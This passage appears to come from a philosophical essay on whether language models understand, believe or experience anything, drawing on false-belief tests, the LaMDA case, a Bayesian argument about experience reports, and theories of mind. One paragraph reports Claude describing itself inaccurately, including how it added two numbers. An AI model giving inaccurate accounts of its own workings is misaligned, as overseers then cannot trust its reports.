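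Explaining an output by the model's training also often doesn't rule out explaining it by reasoning. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" means predicting a token, but it is also a small exercise in logic. A network could learn to reason while learning to predict, or it could just memorize this sentence, which is among the most famous in logic. The training objective doesn't determine which of these happens.

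The second condition is harder to assess. Critics can fairly say that their explanation is simpler, but simplicity decides between two explanations only if they are otherwise equally good. In one story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. A model correctly answers that Sally will look in the basket, but next-token prediction would have explained the wrong answer, "the box", just as well. A model that can keep track of what people believe should also do well on quite different stories about mistaken beliefs, while one that has only learned the pattern of a well-known test should fail when a small change alters the right answer. The serious alternative to understanding is that the model has only learned the pattern, which goes well beyond the fact that developers trained it on prediction.

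Grzankowski and colleagues make the comparison a little easy by choosing such a vague rival explanation. With a detailed description of a circuit, such as the one Claude uses to count characters, researchers can make precise predictions without any mental terms. If they had such a description for every answer, a critic could reasonably say that attributing beliefs to the model explained nothing further. A defender would then have to rely on the first condition and argue that the belief consists of the circuit.

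A model's failures are better evidence against understanding than its training objective is, but they also need careful interpretation. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon refuses to operate on the man's injured son, saying, "that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the story said that the mother had died in the crash, so they seemed to be matching a familiar pattern. But people can also miss altered details. When researchers ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's.

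### Reports of experience

Debunking is much more effective against a model's statements about its own experiences. In 2022, engineer Blake Lemoine announced that Google's language model LaMDA, which he worked on, was conscious. In the transcripts he released, LaMDA described itself as aware of its existence and sometimes happy or sad. Human text is full of such statements, so we should expect a model trained on it to produce them whether or not it has experiences.

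Let $E$ mean that a system has experiences and $R$ that it reports them. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(E\mid R)}{P(\text{not }E\mid R)}=\frac{P(R\mid E)}{P(R\mid \text{not }E)}\times\frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not }E)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that we start with a 10% probability that the system has experiences, and that it would report them 90% of the time if it did. If a system without experiences would make such reports only 1% of the time, a report raises the probability to 91%. If training on human text would lead a system without experiences to make such reports 85% of the time, a report raises the probability only to 10.5%.

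Unlike the argument about brain cells, this one meets the Competition condition. Shevlin explains that descriptions of a system's mechanism and of its mind can both be true, but here there are two rival accounts of how the reports came about. People also learn to talk about experience from others, but they learn the word "pain" partly by using it when they are hurt.

The same argument fails to show that a model doesn't know the capital of Australia. Human text explains why the model writes "Canberra", but that text contains information about Canberra, and reading is a normal way to find out about a city. The text also contains information about human pain, but none about whether this particular model is in pain.

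Models have also described themselves inaccurately. A version of Claude that ran a vending machine business in Anthropic's offices offered to deliver goods in person wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". Claude also said that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but it had used a different method.

The argument removes one reason for thinking that models have experiences, but it is not evidence that they have none. It applies equally to a model's denials, since developers can train a model to write that it has no feelings. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), which Shanahan co-wrote, takes a similar position. It finds little reason to take a model's claims of consciousness seriously but describes current models as "surely more than 'stochastic parrots'".

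### Tracking without understanding

Even if researchers established that one part of a model is for tracking capital cities, on both the etiological and the causal-role accounts, it wouldn't follow that the model understands what a capital is. Some of our nerve cells are for tracking blood pressure, and they work just as well in people who have never heard of it. Understanding plausibly requires that the rest of the system can use the information, for example to draw conclusions, explain them and notice mistakes.

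If every part of a model is only for predicting tokens, that would be a serious obstacle to understanding on theories like Millikan's, which tie what a mental state is about to its function. But on some theories of mind, history doesn't matter. Daniel Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as rational. On that view, Swampman has beliefs from the moment he appears, and a language model might have some whatever it was trained to do.

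Jerry Fodor held that a belief is an internal state that has a certain content and plays the right causal role. Grzankowski and colleagues use undemanding accounts like this one to support a position they call modest inflationism. On this view, we can credit a model with beliefs, desires and knowledge if it meets the accounts' conditions, but they are much more cautious about consciousness. They accept that Fodor's account may leave out much of what human belief involves, but argue that a model that satisfied it would still have something mental, though thinner than what people have.

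Others hold that a word gets its meaning from its role in reasoning. On this view, a system means *and* by "and" if it infers "A and B" from A and B, and infers each of them from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical switch can follow the same pattern, by turning on a light only when both its inputs are on, but the switch doesn't mean anything. The objection works for a single word but is less convincing for a system that uses thousands of words in ways that depend on one another, as a language model does.

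Shevlin suggests that everyday mental concepts differ in how much they depend on mechanism. Some people report having no mental images, yet they can mentally rotate a shape and tell whether it matches another. We say they do this without imagery, not with a different kind of imagery, so our concept of imagery depends on how a person does the task. Belief seems to depend much less on mechanism. If understanding is like belief, a model that can explain, apply and correct what it writes may understand it, regardless of how it was trained. If understanding is more like imagery, we need to find out which mechanisms it requires and look for them in the trained network.
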